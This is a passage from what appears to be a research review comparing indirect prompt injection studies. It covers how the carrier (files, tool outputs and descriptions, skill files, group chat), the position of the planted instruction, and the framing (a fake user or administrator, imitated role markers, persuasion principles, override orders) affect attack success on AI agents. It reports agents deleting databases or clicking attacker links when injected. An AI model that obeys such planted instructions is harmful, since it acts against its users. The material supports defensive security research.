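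This distinction may help explain carrier effects. If a model ignores an instruction because it looks irrelevant, moving it to where it looks relevant might get the model to follow it. But a model that recognises the instruction as an attack will probably do so wherever it appears. Guo and colleagues' published split combines all the carriers. Breaking the same data down by carrier could test this idea.

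### Carrier rankings differ between agents

Guo and colleagues' eight agents differed far more from one another than most carriers did:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
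| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

Almost no injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 or the two Claude models in any carrier, so there is essentially no ranking of carriers to measure for them. The tool-use results rest on GPT-4o for the same reason. In that testbed, injections succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against every newer model except Gemini.

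Models with such low rates can still be vulnerable. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers who could revise their texts broke all 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 30 tool-use cases. Three fixed texts never succeeded, but text from their trained attacker succeeded in 33.3% of the cases. The agent read the instruction every time, and the fixed texts failed even in the places that the trained attacker had chosen. A study comparing carriers with only the fixed texts would therefore have found no differences in these cases, even if a better text might reveal some.

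The agents that did comply differed in which sources they were most vulnerable to. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini was most vulnerable to cloud drive documents and calendar entries. In the coding tests, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini all followed injected instructions more often when they were in documentation than in code or data.

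Gemini's coding results show that the choice of carrier should also depend on how likely the agent is to open it. Gemini opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, even though it was asked to skim the documentation, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. When it did read the documentation, it often followed the injected instruction, though the rate is unstable because there were so few of these runs. An attacker who looked only at conditional ASR might choose the README for Gemini, and the attack would nearly always fail.

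### The text may favour some carriers

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they infer an agent's trust in a file from the agent's behaviour rather than measuring it directly. They use the same text in every carrier, which rules out differences in wording, but that text may suit some carriers better than others.

The paper prints only one fixed text, the message posing as the user, which tells the model to carry out the injected goal first and then return to the user's task. The researchers say they used this text to compare agents and to test the effect of placement separately from content. They don't explicitly link it to the tables by carrier and position, but it is probably the text used there too, because they say all the measurement experiments used an identical text.

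If so, the researchers ranked the carriers using a note from the user that says "do this first". Such a note is believable in a TODO file, where developers leave themselves reminders, but out of place in a table of temperatures. The word "first" also makes more sense in a file that the agent reads before starting than in one it opens halfway through. The printed version addresses the model as GPT-4, which would be wrong for the other agents if the researchers left it unchanged. An instruction written as a code comment might do better in source files and worse in a README. The published ranking may therefore reflect the wording of this note as much as the choice of carrier.

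The appendix gives some evidence that the ranking is useful beyond the cases that produced it. Moving the fixed text to the kinds of carrier that had worked best against GPT-4o in training raised conditional ASR by 9 points on new goals and by 38 points on new user tasks. The size of the benefit is uncertain because, judging by the number of test cases, the first figure covers only three goals and the second only two user tasks. Because the text was fixed, the test also can't show whether the ranking would hold with different wording.

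GPT-5.4 could not reliably guess the best place for the instruction. When it chose the carrier and position separately for each tool-use case, its first choice succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 53% for the fixed ranking. Its choices did better than the fixed ranking on some workflow comparisons and about as well on coding. Researchers who want to find an agent's weakest carrier should therefore test the carriers directly.

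### Differences that come from the role or the request

The largest difference in Guo and colleagues' coding data is between files and the two places they tested for comparison, which were the end of the user's request and the description of the tool that runs commands. GPT-5.4 never deleted the account database when the injected instruction was in a file, but it did so in 66% of runs with the instruction in the request and 67% with it in the tool description. For the discriminatory function, the rate was 100% from both the request and the tool description, compared with at most 10% from any type of file. The attacker can't edit the request, but tool descriptions often come from third parties.

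*LivePI* has a similar result for group chat. Injections there succeeded in all 15 cases with every model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never complied with email or local documents. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw, the personal assistant program they tested, which passes group messages to the model as user messages and passes emails and files as tool results. Chat looks like a uniquely dangerous carrier, but at least part of the danger lies in the role that OpenClaw gives it. (The chat messages also used a more direct wording than the other carriers.)

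It would be natural to conclude that a tool description is always more dangerous than a tool's output. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, show that this is wrong. They placed identical text in one or the other for 13 models, using the AgentDojo benchmark, which also supplied Guo and colleagues' tool-use tasks. Averaged over the models, ASR was 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, but this small difference hides large ones in opposite directions:

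| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18–41%, depending on the set of tasks |

Of the 78 pairs of language models, 35 changed order when the injected text moved to a different carrier. A statistical model that gave each language model its own carrier effect fitted the data far better than one with a single effect for all (likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036 with 12 degrees of freedom). Variation between goals was larger still, and the study mainly used one family of texts.

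A tool description is in the prompt from the start, but an agent sees a tool's output only if it calls the tool. Sakib and colleagues count all runs, including any in which the agent never called the tool, so this difference in delivery could explain some of the cases in which descriptions did better. It can't explain the result for GPT-4.1, which complied less with descriptions even though they were always present. It probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.4 either, because Guo and colleagues checked delivery and still found a rate of only 0.3% for tool outputs.

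A pilot test on the target model can help in choosing the carrier. Sakib and colleagues used three of the four sets of tasks to predict which of the two carriers would be more dangerous for a model on the fourth set, and they were right in 76.9% of cases. The confidence interval is wide (59.6% to 92.3%) because they had only 13 models, and the pattern did not hold for models from a provider they had left out.

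The harness and the user's request can change the results even when the model stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to skill files than to email in OpenClaw, but Wei and colleagues found the opposite in Nanobot, another agent program, where attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time through skill files and 62.5% through email. Each carrier had at most 40 cases, so the gap is five cases or fewer, and the reversal is weak evidence that the harness matters.

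The user's request has a much clearer effect. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), an injection in a test file succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the user asked Codex, with GPT-5.4, to run the tests, and in 5.0% when the user asked it to fix a bug. The agent may have had less reason to open or run the file while fixing the bug, so the difference does not necessarily mean that it was less likely to follow the injection after reading it. With the same model and the request to run the tests, the injection succeeded in only 11.8% of runs in OpenCode, another coding agent.

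A defence can also appear to work against instructions in one carrier but not in another. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent, using three models and the banking tasks. It reduced ASR from 18.1% to 10.4% for instructions in tool outputs, but for instructions in tool descriptions ASR was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack in both places, but reduced the agent's success on the user's own tasks from 64.6% to 27.1%.

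## Placing the instruction early or late

Papers often describe an injected instruction as "early" or "late", but "early" can mean that the instruction is near the top of a document, in a field near the start of one tool result, or in a tool result that arrives at an early step of the run. The same instruction can be early in one sense and late in another, and being early makes agents more likely to follow it in some senses and less likely in others.

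### What changes when an instruction moves

Moving an instruction can change how much text separates it from the model's next action, what the model reads before it, and how likely the model is to read it at all.

| Move | Distance to the next action | Read beforehand | Chance of being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the top of a document to the bottom | Shorter by up to the length of the document | The rest of the document | Lower if the agent opens only part of the file |
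| From the first field of a tool result to the last | Shorter by up to the length of the result | The other fields | Nearly the same, since the fields arrive together |
| From an early step to a late step | The same when the agent first reads it | All the earlier tool results and the agent's own work | Lower, since the run may end first |

The distance in the last row stays the same because the harness appends each new tool result to the end of the input. Suppose a run takes 15 tool calls and each result is 1,000 tokens long. In both the first result and the tenth, an instruction at the top is about 1,000 tokens from the point where the model starts to write its next call, and an instruction at the bottom is right beside it. But by the tenth result the model has already read 9,000 tokens of harmless output, and an instruction there can influence only five more calls, compared with 14 for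 an instruction in the first.

### Earlier steps and later fields

In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered them at an earlier step, and also when they appeared in a later field of the tool result.

Their benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 simulated systems, such as hospital billing and railway booking. A language model wrote the systems as working programs. The tasks take 15.6 steps on average, so they leave much more room for a depth effect than Rashidi's three-tool tasks. The researchers first ran the tasks without an attack to see which text fields the agent read and when, then placed injections only in those fields. To vary depth, they planted the instruction in the earliest field the agent would read, the second earliest or a random one. To vary field order, they compared the last writable field in a tool response with the next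 in rank and with a random one.

Both comparisons used the same style of attack, a message that poses as the user and supplies a ready-made tool call. In the main experiments, this style's average ASR ranged from 31% (Qwen3-4B) to 76% (GPT-4.1), so rates could still rise or fall substantially. Mou and colleagues plot the results of both comparisons but describe only their direction in the text, without rates or confidence intervals.

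The two findings are compatible because an instruction can have both advantages. Suppose an agent begins a task by opening a patient's record that ends with a notes field. An instruction in that field comes immediately before the model's next action, with almost the whole run still ahead. Mou and colleagues varied depth and field order separately, so their results don't show whether the two advantages add up.

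Neither comparison completely isolates timing. The earliest field an agent reads and a randomly chosen one are usually different kinds of field, perhaps a patient's notes and a comment on a bill. The injected message also asks the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, which makes less sense late in a run. The agent read every chosen field in the runs without an attack, but it could take different steps in the attacked run, so it has more opportunities to miss a late instruction than an early one.

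Field order is similarly hard to isolate, because records often begin with names and identifiers and end with free text, so the last writable field may also be the one where an instruction looks least out of place. Shuffling the fields without changing their contents would separate the effect of position from the effect of content. The test should also keep the output format constant, because Mou and colleagues found substantially higher attack success rates when tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML.

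Other evidence on depth is mixed. Rashidi calculates that each additional step cut the odds of success to about a third of their previous value, but his figure includes runs in which the injected instruction was not delivered. Guo and colleagues' test of reading order was inconclusive.

*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, with an instruction visible either in the first screenshot or only in a later one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late version and Sonnet 3.7 to the early one, but attacks on both models often succeeded with either version. In the email tests, the early instruction could be in the first message in the inbox and the late one in the last message, so the instruction's position in the inbox changed along with when the agent saw it.

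A cleaner depth experiment would replay the same tool result, containing the instruction, after zero, five or ten harmless calls. Every run would then deliver the instruction in the same carrier, with the same wording and the same distance to the next action.

### The end of the document

The idea that injections work best at the end of a document dates back at least to *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023). Each prompt in its benchmark, BIPIA, contains a user's request and outside content, such as an email, news article or table, with a malicious instruction at the beginning, middle or end of that content. The benchmark has no agent loop. Across four models, instructions at the end had the highest attack success rate, followed by those at the beginning and then those in the middle. The paper suggests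 that models learn this bias from training examples that mostly put the instruction last.

Another of their results suggests that the end of the whole input may matter more than the end of the document. Averaged over 25 models, ASR was 19.7% when the task was to summarise an article but only 6% to 8% when it was to answer a question about an email, a web page or a table. Yi and colleagues point out that the user's question followed the content in the question-answering prompts, while nothing from the user followed the article in the summarisation prompts. The tasks differ in other ways, so prompt order may not explain the whole gap. An agent that has just opened a file is in much the same situation as the summarising model, because the file's contents are usually the last thing in its input.

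Later results don't consistently favour placing the instruction at the end. Guo and colleagues found that doing so had a clear advantage with GPT-4o but almost none with GPT-5.4 on coding tasks. In Kao and colleagues' README benchmark, the instruction's location made no clear difference.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, used five positions instead of three. The researchers put the injection before the document, after it, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They had two classes of goal, one concerning the agent's actions and the other the model's behaviour. These are the injection rates:

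| Position | Kimi-K2.6, behaviour | Kimi-K2.6, actions | GPT-5.5, behaviour | GPT-5.5, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 6% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| One quarter through | 61% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Halfway | 58% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Three quarters through | 53% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| After the document | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

For Kimi-K2.6, placing the instruction inside the document rather than at its edge makes a very large difference, while placing it early or late inside the document makes a small one. Testing only the start, middle and end would suggest that Kimi is most vulnerable in the middle. Testing at one quarter, one half and three quarters would suggest that earlier placement works slightly better. Both conclusions would be accurate, so a study has to say exactly where its "start" is, because an instruction placed before the first heading may have a very different effect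 from one placed after the first paragraph.

The pattern could also be specific to the defence, because all of these runs used a strong form of spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The attack was adapted to that defence and used content markers of its own. It may need genuine document text on both sides to work, and an injection at either edge of the document has text on only one side.

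### Hidden instructions in papers that models grade

The studies above mostly hold the wording fixed, which leaves open whether the most effective position depends on the wording. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Wharton School, tested two wordings in each of three positions. Models graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10. The concise wording was a single sentence asking for full marks, while the verbose one was a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions and demanded a perfect score on every criterion. Each model graded every paper ten times in each of the six conditions and ten times with no injection, for about 1,440 gradings per condition.

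In most conditions, the injections barely changed the scores. The average increase across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro was 2.6 percentage points. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini. On the research papers, the verbose wording raised Gemini's scores by more than 10 points when placed at the beginning or in the middle, but had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20 points on average, and rose most when the verbose wording came at the end.

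When Wanjura and colleagues pooled results from the three newer models, the beginning was the most effective position. That ranking probably reflects Gemini alone and shouldn't be applied to Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which showed little sensitivity to position.

The GPT-4o mini results also show why it was useful to test each wording at every position. The concise wording, a single sentence, had a notable effect only at the end, while the verbose paragraph raised scores at all three positions. A researcher who tested only the sentence would have concluded that position decides whether the attack works on this model, and one who tested only the paragraph would have thought position was secondary.

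The newer models also mentioned the injection more often when it was in the middle of a paper (4.1% of gradings) than when it was at the beginning or end (0.1%), perhaps because an instruction that interrupts the paper's argument is more conspicuous. But these models resisted the injection far more often than they mentioned it, so counting mentions would greatly understate their resistance.

The models in this experiment graded papers rather than acting as agents. They received the whole paper at once, and following the instruction meant changing a number, with no tool call and no later step at which to reconsider. The experiment also measured the change in average score rather than an ASR. If a paper would normally get 50% and obedience meant full marks, a 10-point rise in the average could mean that the model obeyed completely in one grading out of five, or that it was slightly more generous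 in every grading. The results are good evidence that position effects differ between models and wordings, but we can't use them to predict how often an agent would carry out an instruction planted at the top of a README.

### Places within a skill file

In *POISE*, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared places within SKILL.md using an agent that takes actions. They added one instruction to run a bundled script, a harmless stand-in for an attack, and tested Codex with GPT-5.2 on skills from two benchmarks, Skill-Inject and SkillsBench. The table shows how often the script ran in at least one of two attempts.

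| Place | Text | Skill-Inject | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the file's header | Standalone sentence | 67/75 (89.3%) | 67/81 (82.7%) |
| Random line in the body | Standalone sentence | 47/75 (62.7%) | 45/81 (55.6%) |
| End of a setup section | Written to fit | 15/15 (100%) | 17/19 (89.5%) |
| Step in a numbered list | Written to fit | 53/60 (88.3%) | 53/62 (85.5%) |

The numbered-list counts are the totals for both places minus the setup-section results. These figures overstate how often single attempts succeeded, although Hao and colleagues report first-attempt success rates above 70% for both places.

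The setup section had no failures in its 15 Skill-Inject cases, but this is weak evidence that it is better than a numbered list. Only seven of all 75 cases were failures, so 15 cases would include none of them by chance about one time in five.

The gap between random lines and the two chosen places, the setup section and the numbered list, is large, but the wording of the instruction changed along with its place. For the chosen places, a language model generated an instruction to match the surrounding text. For the random lines, it generated a standalone sentence from the command alone. Testing a standalone sentence in the setup section, or a matched one at a random line, would have shown how much of the gap came from wording and how much from placement.

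The header and the random lines make a better comparison, because both received a standalone sentence from the same generator. The header did 27 points better on each benchmark. Its position at the top of the file may not explain the difference, because the harness also copies the header's description into the system prompt when the session starts. This gives the injected sentence a more authoritative role and places it before the task, and either change could produce the difference.

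Codex's file-reading tool shows roughly the first 200 lines by default, so an instruction further down a long skill might never reach the model. Hao and colleagues therefore added a sentence to every header that asked the agent to read the whole file and warned that later sections contained required steps. That warning may have made the agent more likely to follow a planted step once it reached one. Having the harness load the whole file without comment would have been a neutral control. Claude Code and OpenClaw do load skills in full, but the researchers replayed only the instructions written for the setup sections and numbered lists on those agents, so the comparison between places covers only Codex.

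### Whether coming first helps

Placing the injected instruction at the end of a document gave a clear advantage on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the models that Yi and colleagues tested in 2023. On newer models, the results range from no visible effect to an advantage for the beginning and middle, so researchers testing a current model have no good reason to assume that the end is best.

None of these studies isolates a benefit from putting an instruction first in a document that an agent reads. Jia and colleagues put theirs at the top of the skill file but also called it a required first step. The header in Hao and colleagues' experiment changes the instruction's role. Gemini 3 Pro was grading papers, and it was vulnerable to instructions in the middle of a paper as well as at the beginning. Guo and colleagues come closest, with fixed wording and confirmed delivery, and the start was not the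 best position in any of their three testbeds. They probably used "do this first" wording, which should have favoured the start, if anything. A test is still needed on current agents, using an instruction that makes no reference to order, placed at the top of a file in some runs and at the bottom in others, with the agent reading the whole file.

| Study | Meaning of "early" | Model | Delivery controlled? | Direction and size |
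|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Top of a document | Four models available in 2023 | Yes, content was in the prompt | End highest, then beginning, then middle; no rates in the text |
| Guo and colleagues | Top of a carrier | GPT-4o, tool use | Yes, conditional ASR | Start 39.5%, end 51.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Top of a carrier | GPT-5.4, coding | Yes, conditional ASR | Start 12.6%, end 13.0% |
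| *Hidden in Memory* | Top of a document | Kimi-K2.6, behaviour goals | No separate delivery rate | 6% before the document, 61% a quarter through, 3% after it |
| Wanjura and colleagues | Top of a paper | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, paper was in the prompt | Score up more than 10 points from the beginning or middle of longer papers, no effect from the end |
| Wanjura and colleagues | Top of a paper | GPT-4o mini | Yes, paper was in the prompt | End highest; score up nearly 20 points averaged over conditions |
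| Hao and colleagues | Header of a skill file | GPT-5.2 in Codex | Partly, by asking the agent to read the whole file | Header 89.3%, random body line 62.7% on Skill-Inject |
| Mou and colleagues | Early field of a tool result | From the benchmark's seven models | Partly, fields read in runs without an attack | Later fields higher; no rates in the text |
| Mou and colleagues | Early step | From the benchmark's seven models | Partly, fields read in runs without an attack | Earlier steps higher; no rates in the text |
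| Rashidi | Early step | GPT-4o-mini | No, but inferred from tool calls | ASR 60% at step 1, 10% at step 3; conditional ASR 67% and 29% |
| Guo and colleagues | Early in the reading order | GPT-5.4, one workflow task | Yes, conditional ASR | 6.8% when read first, 3.5% to 5.4% later; intervals overlap |
| *VPI-Bench* | First screenshot | Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 | No separate delivery rate | Late higher for 3.5, early higher for 3.7 |

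## Varying the claimed sender and the tone

Most test injections pose as a message from the user, cite a policy or stress urgency, and few simply state what they want. Papers often call all of these framings "authority", but they make different claims. An injection that poses as the user claims a role that developers train models to obey. An "administrator" usually has no role of its own in the model's input, so the effect of that claim depends only on how the model responds to the word.

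### What papers call authority

The table applies the main framings to the README line about visited.txt.

| Framing | What it adds | In the README example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed user | The user's name or voice | The line appears as a request from the developer |
| Claimed system | A notice from the software around the agent | The line appears as a notice from the coding tool |
| Claimed administrator | A person or body with power over the work | The line appears as company policy |
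| The agent itself | Imitated reasoning, or a reference to past behaviour | The line reads like the agent's own note on what to do next |
| Imitated role format | Markers that resemble the start of a new message | The line sits inside an apparent user message |
| Override | An order to drop earlier instructions | The file takes the place of the test run |
| Urgency | A deadline or a penalty | The file has to exist within the hour |
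| Assigned persona | A new job or mode | The agent is now in charge of creating files |
| Stated benefit | A reason that appeals to the user's interests | The file will make the test report complete |

One injected text often combines several of these framings. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* words its authority appeal as an administrator's policy notice that also describes the requested step as a legal requirement and a condition for seeing the page. If this text succeeds more often than a plain request, any of the three could be the reason.

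### Four framings on GPT-4o-mini

In Study 3, Rashidi compared four framings on the 20 office tasks he had used to study depth. He always put the instruction in the first tool result and kept each task's requested action and target the same across framings. The neutral wording was a short note asking the agent to also send the data to the target. The helpful wording added that this would complete the answer and keep everyone informed. The persona wording told the agent it was in a data-relay mode and had to act before it answered the user. For the authority wording, he reused the texts from Study 1, which announced a system update, an administrator's override or a compliance export.

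| Framing | Carried out | Read but not carried out | Unread | ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 13 | 2 | 25% | 28% |
| Helpful | 11 | 8 | 1 | 55% | 58% |
| Authority | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Persona | 15 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 79% |

Delivery hardly varied, so almost all of the difference comes from what the agent did after it had read the instruction.

These results don't show that authority wording in particular works. The gap between authority and neutral wording is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and Rashidi calculates that the study was too small to detect it reliably. Even if the gap is real, the helpful wording did about as well as the authority wording, and the persona wording did better.

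Rashidi also reports that no pairwise comparison reached significance, but he compared only authority with each of the other framings. Fisher's exact test on his counts for persona and neutral gives p ≈ 0.004, which stays below 0.05 after a correction for all six possible pairs. So there is fairly good evidence that framing matters for this model, but not that authority is the reason.

It's harder to say which part of the framing is responsible. The persona text assigns a new mode, but it also makes the action compulsory and puts it before the answer to the user, so it contains some procedural disguise. The neutral text lacks a sender, a reason and any hint of obligation, and any of these omissions could explain why it did worst. Rashidi also used only one sentence pattern for each of the three new framings, and another neutral sentence might have done better or worse. A cleaner comparison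 would start from the neutral sentence and add one element at a time, with several wordings of each version.

The effect may also depend on the goal. In the four calendar tasks, authority wording succeeded three times and neutral wording never did, while in the four deletion tasks each succeeded twice. Rashidi suggests that the persona wording suits file tasks, where it succeeded all four times, because relaying data resembles reading a document and passing it on. With four runs per combination of wording and goal, these are only ideas to test in a larger study.

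These results all come from a 2024 model. Rashidi tried only the authority texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, which never complied, so the experiment can't show whether a quieter wording would have worked.

### Persuasion principles on web pages

The TRAP benchmark compares more framings on more models. It tests agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combines 18 user tasks with seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and five techniques for manipulating language models, for a total of 630 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to the attacker's site.

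Across six models, the attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The success rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low rate may be partly due to limited ability, since it completed only 22% of the user tasks even without an attack.

The paper gives each principle's share of the successes, which is easy to misread as a success rate. Each principle appears in 540 runs (18 tasks × 5 techniques × 6 models), so dividing its number of successes by 540 gives its success rate.

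| Principle | Claim in the wording | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others finished the task this way | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency | The agent has always clicked here before | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | The sender will return the favour | 134 | 24.8% |
| Authority | An administrator's policy requires it | 130 | 24.1% |
| Scarcity | Access expires soon | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | The sender appreciates the agent's help | 113 | 20.9% |
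| Unity | The sender and the agent are on the same team | 99 | 18.3% |

Authority's success rate is close to the average here, and scarcity, the tactic closest to urgency, has the same rate as authority. The ranking also varies between models. Authority accounted for the most successes against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, whereas GPT-5 was most vulnerable to social proof and consistency.

TRAP doesn't test a neutral wording, so it can rank the principles but can't show that any of them works better than a plain request. The wordings also differ in ways other than the principle they use. The social proof text says that clicking helped other people finish the same task, which gives the agent a practical reason to click as well as the example of other people.

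The type of control had a much larger effect than the principle. On one email task, TRAP's researchers paired 35 injections that differed only in whether the agent had to click a button or a link:

| Model | Button | Link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |

This may be an effect of the apparent sender. A button looks like part of the site, while a link inside a message looks like another user wrote it. If so, an injection can benefit from the site's authority without mentioning it. But many real sites would stop a reviewer or an email sender from adding a working button, so the higher rates may not carry over to them.

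The user's request can also make an agent more likely to follow instructions in a particular part of a page. On the LinkedIn copy, the researchers compared requests that sent the agent to a profile's "About" section with requests that left the location open. Naming the section raised ASR for injections there from 52% to 59% and lowered it for injections elsewhere, for example from 29% to 20% in the recommendations. The paper's breakdown by model gives much lower rates for the "About" section (16% to 27% without the cue and 26% to 30% with it), so the size of the effect is unclear, though its direction is the same in all three models. The agent may trust a section more when the user has named it, or it may read that section more carefully.

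Another experiment kept the persuasion principles but changed up to a fifth of the injection's text so that it mentioned the user's task. For example, an offer of access to "the content" became an offer of access to "the event details". Successful injections rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 in 210 runs on a food-delivery task. Switching between principles never produced as large a relative change. The paper describes these as the two most vulnerable tasks, but their success rates before the change (3.3% and 6.7%) were far below the benchmark's average of 25%. Something else about the set-up must have differed, and the gain might be smaller for injections that already succeed often.

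### Naming a role and imitating its format

An attacker can attribute an injection to the user in ordinary words or by copying the markers that separate user messages from tool results. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared two formats for injections with the same content. In the plain version, an attention-grabbing opening and the instruction appeared as ordinary text in a tool result. In the other version, imitated markers made the opening look like a system message and the instruction like a user message.

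They also tested a longer text, an invented seven-turn conversation in which an assistant agrees to carry out the attacker's goal. One version named the speakers in plain words, and the other set off each turn with imitated markers. The table gives the average ASR over six open-weight models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injections in tool results.

| Injected text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
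|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Same instruction with imitated markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Conversation with speakers named in words | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Same conversation with imitated markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The conversation gives the cleanest evidence, because both versions identify the same speakers and contain the same words. Naming the roles was much less effective than imitating their format. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that models confuse the sources of text, but it also shows that experiments need to test a claimed role and an imitated format separately.

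The effect varies by model. On InjecAgent, the markers raised ASR for the plain instruction from 0% to 57.3% with GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% with Grok-2. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's own message format has weak markers, which gives an attacker less to imitate.

A harness could remove a model's markers from tool results before the model reads them. This would stop injections that copy the markers exactly, but Chang and colleagues report that altered markers still worked, as did markers borrowed from other models. The more closely the borrowed format resembled the target model's own, the higher the ASR.

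### Claimed authority in ordinary conflicts

Research on conflicting instructions controls authority cues more tightly, although it doesn't involve attacks. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of formatting rules that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing in English and writing in French. One rule was in the system message and the other in the user message. When there was only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model.

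The experiment also tested emphatic language. Adding a sentence to the system message insisting that the model must always follow its rule raised average obedience to that rule across the six models from 23.5% to 33.4% with short prompts. The gain was smaller with longer prompts, from 26.0% to 30.7%.

Explaining which rule had priority worked much better. When Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and stated which should win, the models obeyed the preferred rule an average of 61.7% of the time with the statement in the system message and 69.9% with it in the user message. All six models did better with the statement in the user message, which officially has less authority. For these models, the stated priority affected obedience more than the role of the message containing it.

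A later version of that study also tested claims of social authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that attributing a rule to a CEO within a single user message influenced the models more than putting the rule in the system message did.

Laddha and colleagues ran a newer and much larger test, with 14 open-weight models and 1,080 scenarios in which up to five instructions conflict. In one experiment, they labelled a line as the policy of the operator (whoever deploys the agent) and sent it in either the real system message (the developer message for some models) or a user message. On tasks about calling tools and writing files, the line won less often from the system message when it came first in the input. This was true of every model, with thinking on or off, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

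The line had its label in both places, so the comparison shows that the real role gave it no advantage. Measuring how much the label helped persuade the model would take a third condition with the same line unlabelled.

A different experiment by Laddha and colleagues comes closer to testing written claims of rank. They tagged each instruction with a priority from 1 to 6 and told the model to follow the one with the lowest number. With thinking off, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model followed this rule 51% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version 94%. More capable models are evidently better at acting on a rank stated in the text. An attacker who could forge such a tag might benefit from the same ability, unless the model had also learned to ignore tags in tool results.

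These experiments apply only partly to agents. They make it plausible that a written claim of rank can influence a model even when the message containing it has no special standing. But they mostly test which of two harmless rules a model will follow when it must break one. An agent that encounters an injection can usually finish the user's task without following the injection, and the requested action is often suspicious in itself. Geng and colleagues also did not put any instructions in tool results, which models now learn to treat with caution.

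Whether a claimed source should matter also depends on whether the text gives information or a command. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note attributed to a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. The models judged badly, but a source's reliability is at least relevant to whether an answer is true. Naming a verified source in a web page, however, shouldn't affect whether an agent follows the page's commands, because the page has no authority to give them.

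### When the wording gives the attack away

Claims of authority can also backfire. Developers train models on known attacks, and the best known include messages that announce an override or cancel all earlier instructions. Wording that makes one model comply could therefore help another model, or a filter, recognise the attack.

TRAP has some evidence for this. Its five manipulation techniques each appear in 756 runs, so their counts can be converted into rates in the same way as the principles:

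| Technique | ASR |
|---|---|
| Strings of odd characters and words after the instruction | 30.7% |
| Imitated reasoning steps | 29.9% |
| Repeated examples of compliance | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 20.4% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 14.6% |

The bluntest technique, an order to ignore earlier instructions, succeeded least often, at about half the rate of the top three. Training against such orders could explain this, but the order also mentions security checks and a trusted sender, which could raise suspicion on their own.

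Individual runs are less consistent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted the administrator's policy notice on one review task, but on a related task it reported that a friendly message offering a shortcut was suspicious. GPT-5 ignored the policy notice while looking for discount codes, then clicked a role-play injection in an email. The researchers suggest that safety training may work better against friendly manipulation than against institutional language, which is the opposite of what the backfire idea predicts. Two runs on different tasks can't show which is right, particularly since Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with one injection in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in an identical second run.

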